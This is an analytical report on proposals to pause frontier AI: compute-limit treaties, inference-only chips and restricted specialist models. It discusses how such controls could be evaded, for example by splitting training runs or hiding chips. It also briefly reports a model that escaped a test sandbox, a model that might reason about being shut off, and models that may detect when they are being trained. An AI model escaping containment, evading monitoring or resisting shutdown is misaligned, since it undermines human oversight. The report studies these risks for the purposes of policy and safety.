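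Villalobos and Atanasov, who collected data on more than 360 biology models for Epoch AI, found that the field grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly, even without a treaty. Refusing an exemption would therefore mainly hurt the few groups that build very large general models of biology. Many geneticists and chemists could probably do their work with training runs below 10²² FLOP.

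### Why a fixed limit weakens

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a company that obeyed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could in three years train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is 27 times the limit.

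To hold AI ability constant for three years, the parties would have to lower the threshold for forbidden training to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and the cluster limit from 16 H100s to less than one. Inspectors would then have to search for single chips. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they don't want anyone to monitor those.

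Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most modern chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress at once. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster than threefold a year. Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic says this was about half of what GPT-3 took, which would be around 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate. The treaty would allow a run of that size if inspectors approved it. The claim is the company's own, but even a tenfold saving would equal about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

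MIRI expected some of this when it proposed the limits in late 2025. It imagined that a treaty might take effect one or two years later, and it set the limits low partly for that reason. As of December 2026, a year later, the threefold rate means that 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ in 2025, so a developer at the limit could roughly match DeepSeek-V3. The safety margin below that model is gone, and no government has signed the treaty.

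In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were probably not capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer, so they focused their proposed rules on training. They said the rules would have to cover inference too once models could automate much of AI development. METR's estimate that AI nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's work suggests that this point is close, if it hasn't already passed. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules on what companies may do with the models they already have, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive than limits on training.

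### The limits on research and their cost to science

To keep the training limits useful for longer, Article VIII also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would class each line of research as either controlled, meaning officials monitor it, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scientists could work freely on diagnosis, drug discovery, materials or the climate, as long as the work didn't advance AI's general abilities.

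Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because companies could still improve their models through better algorithms if only computation were limited.

It would be hard to apply that proviso in biology, where researchers use many of the same methods as the makers of chatbots. *dnaHNet* (2026) presents a new network design for DNA and tests how well different designs rank mutations by their effect on proteins, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory measurements and 0 means none. The new design scored 0.33 with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a standard transformer scored 0.16 with slightly more computation. StripedHyena 2, the earlier design used in Evo 2, scored 0.31, so it had already achieved most of the gain over the transformer.

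These runs were small enough that they would not need approval. But a design that handles long DNA sequences efficiently might also handle long texts efficiently, and officials who thought so could restrict the research. Even if they allowed it, a team could use the design in a run above 10²² FLOP only after the Technical Body had added it to the approved list. NVIDIA describes StripedHyena 2 as training significantly faster than transformers, and the drafters want to prevent general-purpose advances of that kind.

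Biologists might lose less than this example suggests. The EDEN team compared three kinds of network on DNA from whole communities of microbes, and an ordinary transformer of the type used in Meta's Llama models improved most efficiently as the models grew. If that result holds for other large biology models, scientists could do well with designs already on the list. dnaHNet's developers used different data and far less computation, so we can't tell from these two results how much biology needs new designs.

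The ban on better chips would affect people outside AI research. Article VIII also restricts advances in AI chip manufacturing, so a hospital couldn't count on better hardware to make its computing cheaper. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that scientists sometimes use the same chips for physics and weather simulations.

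Enforcement would have further drawbacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could do the same in neighbouring fields, so a geneticist who designs neural networks might have to explain her work to officials from both countries. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate defining and prohibiting dangerous algorithmic research as "medium" in readiness, meaning that it still needs significant effort, but they see no technical obstacle to defining limits on computation.

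The book's website argues that a legal ban would put off almost all potential researchers, because most people don't want to break the law. That seems plausible for human scientists who need salaries, colleagues and publications, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that can do parts of AI research. The website warns that such systems could make control especially difficult, since people can copy them easily and run them on much less hardware than it took to train them.

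### Could a medical exemption hide general training?

Scher and colleagues don't define "medical technology", so the Director-General would have to decide case by case. A model that finds tumours on scans is clearly medical, but a model that assists doctors is harder to classify, because it has to read letters, weigh evidence, handle statistics and talk to frightened patients. Its developers would have good reasons to train it on ordinary text from the internet. An exemption for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give them as much computation as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, a general model. Even if they were honest about their plans, they might well end up with another general model that also knows medicine.

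Deliberate cheating would be harder, at least in a large run. Inspectors would have the code and the data, and they could test checkpoints for abilities that a medical model shouldn't have. If a tumour detector could write software, for example, it must have been trained on something other than scans. The Technical Body could also repeat parts of the declared computation to confirm that the chips had done what their owner reported.

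But nobody can read trillions of tokens, so inspectors would have to rely on samples and software. A developer could include a lot of programming material by labelling it hospital software. It could also ask an existing frontier model to write millions of imaginary consultations full of general reasoning. Inspectors would have grounds to object to these consultations because the approved list covers methods of generating data, but they would first have to recognise how the text had been produced.

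A company could also try to improve its exempt medical model's general abilities after the supervised run ends. The draft counts computation run by run, and its definition of a training run leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model add up. If they don't, the company could do many further runs just below 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval. MIRI accepts that the rules for counting FLOP need more work. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the training a model has ever received and by keeping exempt models in monitored data centres.

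The exemption would be easier to enforce if it depended on the type of training data instead of the model's purpose. A model trained only on DNA can't write software, whatever its stated purpose, and a simple program can check that a file contains only nucleotide sequences. An exemption for biological sequences would cover successors to ESM3, EDEN and Evo 2 and make it hard to hide general training.

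It would also favour some of the models that biosecurity experts worry about most, since researchers have already used Evo models to design working viral genomes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their safety measures to the government if they used more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. President Trump later revoked the order. MIRI's exemption would need a separate test for biological misuse, because a Director-General who asked only whether a model could lead to superintelligence might approve one that designs viruses.

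The American and Chinese vetoes would provide some protection, since either government could block a model it considered dangerous. But either could also block a harmless model to hold back the other's drug industry, or the two could agree to let each other's doubtful projects through. Other countries could join the Council's discussions of such cases only by invitation, and they would have no vote.

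## Chips that run approved models but cannot train new ones

MIRI's treaty relies on inspectors to check what people do with powerful chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would change the chips themselves. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones.

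Two members of the group, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the science magazine Nautilus. They and a third member, the economist Barry Eichengreen, also summarised it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint ran in English. The three conclude that such a pause is feasible and probably sustainable.

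### Replacing the old chips

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, but only if each can check that the other is keeping to it. They would halt production of training-capable chips, such as the Nvidia chips in today's large data centres, and register the ones already in use. Owners could keep running models on these chips, under inspection, until factories had made enough inference-only chips to replace them. The old chips would then go out of service so nobody could use them to restart the race.

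Governments could control the supply of new chips because few companies can make the equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one.

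China has tried to build its own supply chain. According to Fithian, it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs parts from abroad. He thinks neither China nor the United States could build a complete supply chain in secret if the other's intelligence services were looking for it. Other countries could slow down a superpower that openly refused to pause, but would find it much harder to stop it. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while to interest China in joining. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had halted, so the United States would not have long.

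Existing chips are harder to control. Fithian expects governments to find the vast majority of them through sales and tax records, because a business that hides $10 million of computer equipment loses a large tax deduction. This is a good argument about businesses, but it doesn't apply to a government hiding its own chips, because governments don't need tax deductions.

His better argument is that inspectors could miss quite a few chips as long as they found the large collections. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, so someone with 1,000 hidden chips of the same kind would need 33 to 50 years to repeat it.

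They would also have to make sure that the registered chips weren't secretly training anything, and Fithian accepts that the tools for this need more time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives three methods and says at least one would have to be in place:

- Data centres prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their chips' computation, which leaves little for anything else.
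- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs of the declared work, so that almost no hidden data can leave the data centre along with them.

According to the post, no known prototype met the required standard. States that didn't trust the monitoring could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this would also end the economic benefits of inference. A pause that began soon would therefore depend at first on unfinished technology, and hospitals and firms might lose some of their AI services until the new chips arrived.

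### What training needs that inference does not

A very simple model might have one parameter, the number 2, and multiply its input by that parameter. Given 3, it outputs 6. Inference consists only of this multiplication. If the right answer was 9, the output was 3 too low. A training program multiplies this error by the input to get 9, then adds a small fraction of the result, say 5%, to the parameter. The parameter is now 2.45, so if the model is given 3 again, it outputs 7.35, which is closer to the right answer.

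A real model has billions of parameters in many layers. To train it, the chips have to keep each layer's intermediate results, carry the error back through all the layers and overwrite the parameters, repeatedly. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that each chip must also share its results with all the others before the next step can start, so training a very large model takes tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. For inference, the chips only read the parameters, and a far smaller group can answer a user's question.

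Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires. For example, a designer could leave out the means to overwrite parameters, or make the connections between chips too slow for a large training run.

Manufacturers could also reduce the chip's arithmetic speed, because generating text takes little arithmetic. GPUs, the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells for AI, use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity while a model writes its answer, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). But the model must first read the user's prompt, and chips do this in one large parallel computation that uses their full arithmetic capacity. A chip that reads long medical records quickly would therefore have much of the arithmetic speed that training needs. Manufacturers have begun to put reading and writing on separate chips, as AI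 Central's *Tools For The Job* describes, and Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference unit of Groq, which makes chips suited to writing. Regulators could allow large numbers of writing chips and monitor reading chips more closely.

US export controls show why limiting chip speed alone would not be enough. The controls were meant to stop China from training frontier models, but according to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, they left it with access to Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference. The H20 can also train models, but more slowly, so a developer can partly compensate by buying more of them. The hardwired pause requires chips that are impractical for training even in very large numbers.

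### Building a model into a chip

In the strictest version of the plan, the factory permanently builds an approved model's architecture (the layout of its computation) and parameters into the chip. The Toronto company Taalas already makes a chip like this, the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Ordinary AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy to move data, much of it parameters going from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In the HC1, a single transistor both stores part of a parameter and does the multiplication, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*.

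Taalas claims its chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user and draws about 200 watts. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts this at roughly ten times the speed of a GPU, while Taalas claims 74 times the speed of a particular Nvidia GPU. AI Central noted that nobody had yet published independent tests. The chip is also large for a model of only 8 billion parameters. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would take 125 chips and about 25 kilowatts. That is feasible for a data centre, though Taalas would still have to make 125 different chips work as one.

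Even this chip has some rewritable memory, which holds the user's conversation and adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour. In the example above, the silicon would always contain the 2, but an adapter could add the missing 0.45. A hospital could use an adapter to make the model better at radiology reports, but somebody else could use one to weaken its safeguards, so regulators would probably want the chip to accept only adapters they had approved.

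Adapters might also help with faults that engineers discover after the chips are in use. According to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, Taalas can change a model by altering just two metal layers of the chip, but only before the chip leaves the factory. Suppose governments had approved Mythos 5 and factories had built it into a million chips. Those chips would have contained a model that broke out of Anthropic's test sandbox far more often than Mythos 5.2 later did. Engineers could have added filters and adapters, but fully correcting the model would have required a million new chips.

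*Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that would avoid this problem. Its architecture is fixed, but its parameters are loaded from outside, so the owner could install a corrected model much like a software update. The owner could also install a forbidden model if it had the same architecture. Holliday says inference-only chips could be set up to run only models that have passed safety standards. On a chip like Exstill's, this would require an electronic lock that checks each model for the regulator's digital signature. A skilled attacker might break the lock, but nobody can rewrite parameters that are part of the silicon. Fixed parameters would therefore suit a model that engineers have studied for years better than one released a few months before the pause.

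### How long the pause could last

Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could continue for a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. For example, if a five-month training run takes 100,000 chips today and the computation needed falls by two thirds every year, the estimate MIRI uses, the same run would take about 3,700 chips after three years and only two after ten. If the computation fell by just one third a year, the run would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them.

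These figures are for matching Astra, and a cheater would need more chips to get ahead of it. Progress would probably also slow during the pause, since researchers test new training methods on the kind of chip that the pause removes. But inspectors could not enforce the pause for ten years unless research on training slowed sharply from its recent pace. The three authors accept that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that every such policy may reach a point where training runs are too small to police.

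The hardwired pause has an advantage over pauses that restrict only how people use their chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if factories keep making chips that can train models during a pause, a secret programme could catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. The hardwired pause removes this problem by halting production of those chips, although better algorithms could still make catching up faster.

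The same paper models when two rivals would each still find it worthwhile to keep to a pause, and the result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half what the paper assumes, cooperation can last nearly 32 months, but if it costs double, cooperation fails from the start. Eichengreen and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that governments are in a repeated game, where a country that cheats may gain at once but lose more later when the agreement collapses. This deters cheating only if the other side notices it in time, which again depends on monitoring. Eichengreen and colleagues also admit that policymakers in both countries may not be patient enough for this to work.

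### AI research on permitted models

Holliday argues that inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models, whether people or an AI system did the training. This is correct, because an AI system that designs a better successor still needs suitable chips to train it. But companies could still use the permitted models to prepare the next generation of models, and anyone with hidden chips could test, during the pause, any better training methods the permitted models found. The permitted models could therefore speed up the progress that limits how long the pause can last.

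It is uncertain how much approved models would speed up AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much this will accelerate AI capabilities. New training methods also need testing. Small tests would be possible, since Eichengreen and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and large tests would be much harder to hide.

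Users can also solve more problems with a fixed model, without any training, by letting it make more attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 10% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With two attempts it succeeds 19% of the time, and with 20 attempts 88%. A chip that ran the model ten times as fast could make 20 attempts in the time the old chip took for two. In practice, the gain would be smaller because attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason. Many medical questions also have no program that can check the answer.

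*Beyond Training* (2026) claims that this and similar methods can bring models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP up to frontier level. Faster chips would make all of these methods cheaper to run. Approving a model for a hardwired chip would therefore require estimating what it could do after years of software improvements, as well as testing what it can do now.

Barnett and colleagues say authorities may need to be able to restrict inference as well as training, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait as one option, for example nine months. This could work while new models keep appearing, but in a ten-year freeze every permitted model would complete the nine-month wait within the first year.

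Another option is to put American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies, with access to buildings, messages, code and records of computer use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that these inspectors could probably verify a ban on autonomous AI research. But they would see little outside those companies, and hardwired chips would put fast, cheap models in many other places. Regulators could refuse to approve any model without a filter against AI research, like the one on Claude Fable 5, though the filter would also hinder scientists who build small specialist models.

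### Scientific preserves

Some scientific work needs training-capable chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, calls for a halt to the production of AI training chips and admits that this would disrupt scientific computing, weather modelling and medical imaging. To limit this kind of disruption, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training-capable chips if they declared their work and kept it transparent.

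The three don't name any fields in their article, but large models of proteins and DNA would be obvious candidates, and a preserve for them could be fairly small. About 51 days would be enough for 1,000 H100s running at half speed to train a model the size of the DNA model Evo 2, by the estimate given earlier. The same chips would need decades to train another Astra, so a preserve of this size could be useful to biologists with little risk of being used to train a frontier model, at least until training became far more efficient.

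A preserve would be easier to inspect than MIRI's medical exemption, because the chips would stay at a few known sites. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a declared project was really about biology, and whether its results could help someone make a weapon. The transparency requirement could also put off some of the researchers who would benefit most. A drug company, for instance, may not want its rivals to see its unpublished data on failed compounds. The chips would eventually wear out, so the governments would have to store spares or keep one closely guarded production line open.

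### The economic case

Eichengreen and colleagues argue that countries could keep the economic benefits of inference throughout the pause. They also expect the pause to make model-specific chips more attractive. A company that buys such a chip now may find a few months later that it can't run a better model that has since come out. An analyst told Network World that buyers should therefore treat the chip and model as one short-lived asset. If frontier models stopped changing, the chip could stay useful for as long as it worked.

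The chip maker AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, so it evidently sees a market for hardwired chips even without a pause. Analysts expect the chips to suit steady, high-volume work such as customer service and fraud detection, but think most firms will still prefer flexible GPUs for everything else. During a pause that relied on hardwired chips, firms couldn't buy new GPUs of the kind they use now. A hospital that writes thousands of similar discharge letters would hardly notice, but a small firm that tries a different model every month would lose flexibility it values.

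The savings might also not reach customers. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. Because new frontier models would be banned, no newcomer could train a better one and undercut them. A customer whose chips contained one company's model would also have to replace the hardware to switch to another's.

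## Building specialist models for medicine and science

MIRI's medical exemption and the scientific preserves of the hardwired pause would both let scientists train new models while general AI development was halted. Neither plan specifies what kind of model they should train. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, would allow almost any model that doesn't help AI improve itself. MIRI has described a medical AI that would learn only medical facts, but has advised against building it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, wants a model with knowledge of every subject but no goals. Each idea depends on how much control developers have over what a model learns in training.

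### A ban on self-improvement alone

Millidge proposed in September 2026 that a pause should stop only work towards recursive self-improvement. Under his proposal, companies could not train models to do AI research, design AI hardware or write the code for new AI systems. He would also forbid training on very long tasks that teach a model general strategies for gaining control. Developers could keep training new models for mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, social science and ordinary business software.

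Millidge argues that a treaty forbidding developers from training AI on practice tasks in programming and AI research could speed up science at first. AI models are much better at some things than others, and he thinks this is mainly because of the data and practice tasks that developers choose for them. Practice tasks take money and labour to make, and the leading companies now spend heavily on those in programming and AI research. Under such a treaty, the money and staff could go to biology and materials science instead.

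Millidge accepts that science would eventually fall behind what it could have achieved with self-improving AI. He thinks this might take longer than people expect, because companies racing to improve their models would outbid everyone else for computing power, leaving university laboratories with hardly any.

He also guesses that a developer who used a frontier model's entire data and computing budget on biology could make it 10 to 100 times better at biology. He offers no experiment or calculation for this and doesn't say how he would measure "better". The numbers would make sense if biology now takes up 1% to 10% of a frontier model's training, since giving it the whole budget would multiply its share by 10 to 100. If the benefit were the same as that of 10 to 100 times more computation, it would equal about two to four years of progress at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI uses.

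But this assumes that the other 90% to 99% of the training does nothing for biology. A model that reads biology papers has to understand English, handle statistics and follow an argument, and it learns much of that from other text. Developers might also run short of good biological text long before they spent a frontier budget. They are less likely to run short of DNA sequences, since EDEN and Evo 2 were trained on so many.

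Millidge thinks a biology model would be very unlikely to become good at AI research by accident. He concedes that people could misuse it to design viruses, but considers this an ordinary danger of technology that existing laws and institutions could probably handle.

### A medical AI that learns only medical facts

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a much more cautious way to build a specialist model. In its scenario, one international project does all frontier research and every other developer has had to stop. An AI too weak to be dangerous would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language. Researchers would then train a new model on the translated facts alone, so it would learn nothing about the wider world, how people think or how to reprogram itself.

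MIRI would not train even a biology-only model directly on biology papers, because the model would also learn something about people from them. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by eight points, which surprised the researchers and contradicted their rivals' findings. A translation of the paper for training might keep the drug, the dose, the type of patient and the eight-point drop, but it would leave out the surprise and the rivals.

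MIRI treats everything a model needs to know as a safety risk, but thinks some subjects are far riskier than medicine. It guesses that these include programming, AI research, human psychology, predicting individual people's behaviour, and game theory, the study of conflict and cooperation. Today's chatbots learn all of these because their training text covers nearly everything. A medical model that didn't learn them might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of old age before it showed any warning sign.

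The project would have to stop at the first warning sign. MIRI would count even the sort of sign that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, routinely showed. Researchers could not keep trying fixes until the sign disappeared. MIRI thinks AI companies do this now, and that it favours models that hide their faults over models that have none.

MIRI thinks even this model would become dangerous if researchers kept improving it. Some medical problems require general intelligence, so a model that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general. Medical facts also contain clues to what the translators left out, and MIRI calls these clues "shadows cast by a larger world". For example, a model that had studied the effects of thousands of drugs might infer that somebody gave the drugs, recorded the results and decided what to test next. It could then reason about who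 these people were and whether they might shut it off. A sufficiently intelligent model could also work out programming and machine learning for itself, as people once did.

MIRI would trust at most ten or so people to run such a project. It doesn't think presidents and prime ministers should take its word for who those people are, so it recommends against attempting one.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the exemption in MIRI's draft treaty, which would let inspectors approve medical training runs of any size. The note is about AI that matches or exceeds human researchers. A program that finds tumours on scans is far less capable than that, but a very large medical run might produce AI at that level. Inspectors could stop a run that showed worrying abilities, but the draft would not require them to.

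The stopping rule might also be hard to apply to this model. Researchers have found many of the warning signs in today's models by reading what the models write. A model whose language had no words for people or computers would have few ways to show such a sign.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, is designing a "Scientist AI" that would understand human ambition and deceit much as a historian does, with no stake in who wins. LawZero thinks a system becomes an agent when it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. The nonprofit wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. By Aguirre's test, the model would be strong in intelligence and generality but weak in autonomy.

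*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the main account of the design. The central component is a Predictor, which takes a question and gives a probability. Before training, software would convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what, and when. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states on a certain date that its product is safe. The software would record that the company made this statement, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether it was true.

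To do so, it would approximate Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that half of all new drugs for some disease work, and that companies claim success for 99% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. Once a company has claimed success, the probability that its drug works is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 55%

The claim has barely changed the odds. A chatbot that has learned to imitate company announcements might just repeat it.

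The Predictor's training would also differ from a chatbot's. Companies often train chatbots on how people rate their answers, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this teaches the models to steer people. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of data and get no feedback about what happened after it gave an answer, so its training would not reward it for steering people.

To plan experiments or treatments, engineers would put the Predictor inside ordinary code that people can inspect. The code would propose an action, and the Predictor would estimate how much that action raised the odds of specified harms compared with doing nothing. If the relative increase was above a set limit, the system would give no answer. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million would therefore count about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%.

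Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in the training would favour them. The proof depends on those assumptions, which nobody has yet tested on a full system. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for the software that converts the text, but don't give a finished algorithm.

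The proof does not cover mistakes or deliberate misuse. An AI company could ask the Predictor which of two training methods would work better, and an accurate answer would speed up AI research even if the Predictor did not have that goal. Bengio himself warned in Fortune (2026) that people could misuse even a safe method "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

LawZero's progress in 2026 has been mostly theoretical, but its researchers have also run experiments on existing language models. The models could often detect that someone had disturbed their internal activity and identify the sentence where this happened. The researchers suspect that a model might use such signals to detect when it is being trained. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) described LawZero as a humble nonprofit with the feel of a start-up. It had about 30 employees in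 February and planned to grow to more than 100.

Critics expect the frontier companies to be too far ahead by the time LawZero has a competitive model. A pause would weaken this objection, because those companies would stop developing more advanced models. But MIRI's treaty could also stop the Scientist AI, which would be a general model, probably a large one, and would use new training methods. LawZero would need an exemption from the limit on computation and permission under the restrictions on AI research.

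### Do specialists beat general models?

Most of the evidence that specialists do better comes from narrow tasks, such as those in genomics where small models often beat large ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found something similar when they compared models for identifying medical passages in text. A purpose-built pair of models totaling 122 million parameters had an F1 score of 0.880, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general text model with 395 million parameters. The F1 score falls with both misses and false alarms, and a perfect result is 1.

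The gain came mainly from a better design for the task, not from medical training, so it supports Millidge less than it seems to. When Rathi and Radford retrained their pair on text that was half medical, the score was practically the same, at 0.877.

We can't tell from either result how a specialist would compare with a 2026 frontier model on a scientific problem, and in many cases the two would do different jobs. The protein model ESM-2 can rank thousands of mutations by their likely effect, but it can't read a report on a drug trial or suggest the next experiment. A laboratory could use a general model to read the literature and a specialist to make the predictions. During a pause, the general model would stay as it was while the specialist improved. To be worth training, specialists would therefore only need to do better than frontier models at their own part of the science.

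### Removing a subject from the training data

Millidge says that transfer, the improvement in one domain that comes from training in another, is "not that powerful". Weak transfer would support his case because a biology model would lose little by not being trained on other subjects, and its biology training would be unlikely to make it good at them.

Researchers can measure transfer by training two models that differ only in whether their data include a subject. Rathi and Radford did this with medicine. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed biology related to weapons, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viruses from the data of protein models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering with a method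 that stores each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Subject removed | Related material kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Biology |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Most other science |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp | Other code, general research papers and web text |
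| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | All other proteins |

Rathi and Radford found very little transfer from biology to medicine. Their largest filtered model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The filtered model scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Its knowledge of biology fell slightly, and its results in other subjects didn't noticeably change.

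Getting this result required removing individual medical words and phrases. Removing whole medical documents instead produced a model equivalent to one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation, because other documents still contained some medical text. GPT-2, an earlier model, had learned some French in this way from phrases quoted in English web pages. Millidge's biology developers would have a similar problem, because they would need to find and remove passages about programming and AI research in biology papers.

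O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. On open-ended questions about the sensitive biology, the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

Transfer from other proteins to viral ones was stronger. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models ranked mutations by their effect, using the same kind of scale as dnaHNet's developers. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viruses in the training data and by 0.071 without them. Training on other proteins alone therefore produced about 36% of the improvement, though the share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Leaving out the viruses barely affected results on non-viral proteins, where the models still got 99% of the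 improvement.

Roland and colleagues found the strongest transfer in a trial on children's stories. They removed all the stories about deadlines, and the filtered model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that was 65% of the way through its training. Children's stories on different subjects share most of their vocabulary and structure. The closer two subjects are, the less removing one from the training data limits what a model learns about it. A biology model would probably learn little about chip design, but it might learn a good deal of the statistics and experimental method that AI research also requires.

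Roland and colleagues' method for training a model with removable parts could be useful in a pause. When the model trains on virology, it stores much of what it learns in a small module that the developer can later switch off. Vetted virologists could then use the model with the module on, while everyone else used it with the module off. The method worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it needed one training run instead of five.

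### Would a bigger model stay ignorant?

MIRI fears that a sufficiently intelligent model will infer the removed subjects on its own. At first sight, experiments suggest the opposite, since Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject widened as the models grew.

But the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. In the protein experiment, the filtered models also got better at viruses as they grew. A regulator would care about what the filtered model can do, and a growing gap doesn't limit that. These models were also tiny by frontier standards, and none could have reasoned through a long research problem. The experiments therefore don't test MIRI's prediction, which is about much more intelligent models.

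The 13-billion-parameter language model talkie is a small example of skill in a subject that the training data left out. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). It can't have read about the programming language Python, which did not exist yet. But *Introducing talkie*, the developers' announcement, reports that models trained on such old text could solve some Python problems after seeing a few example programs in the prompt.

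In one case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder, which is almost the same program with a minus sign in place of a plus. This shows that a model can make some use of a skill it was not trained on if someone supplies examples, though the task is much simpler than AI research and the models had 100 tries at each problem.

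Facts are even easier to supply to a filtered model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models research abstracts containing the answers to questions about sensitive biology, the models did well on the questions. A filtered model with a search engine could look up much of what the developers had removed from its training data. Developers would therefore need to restrict the documents and tools a specialist model can use, as well as its training data.

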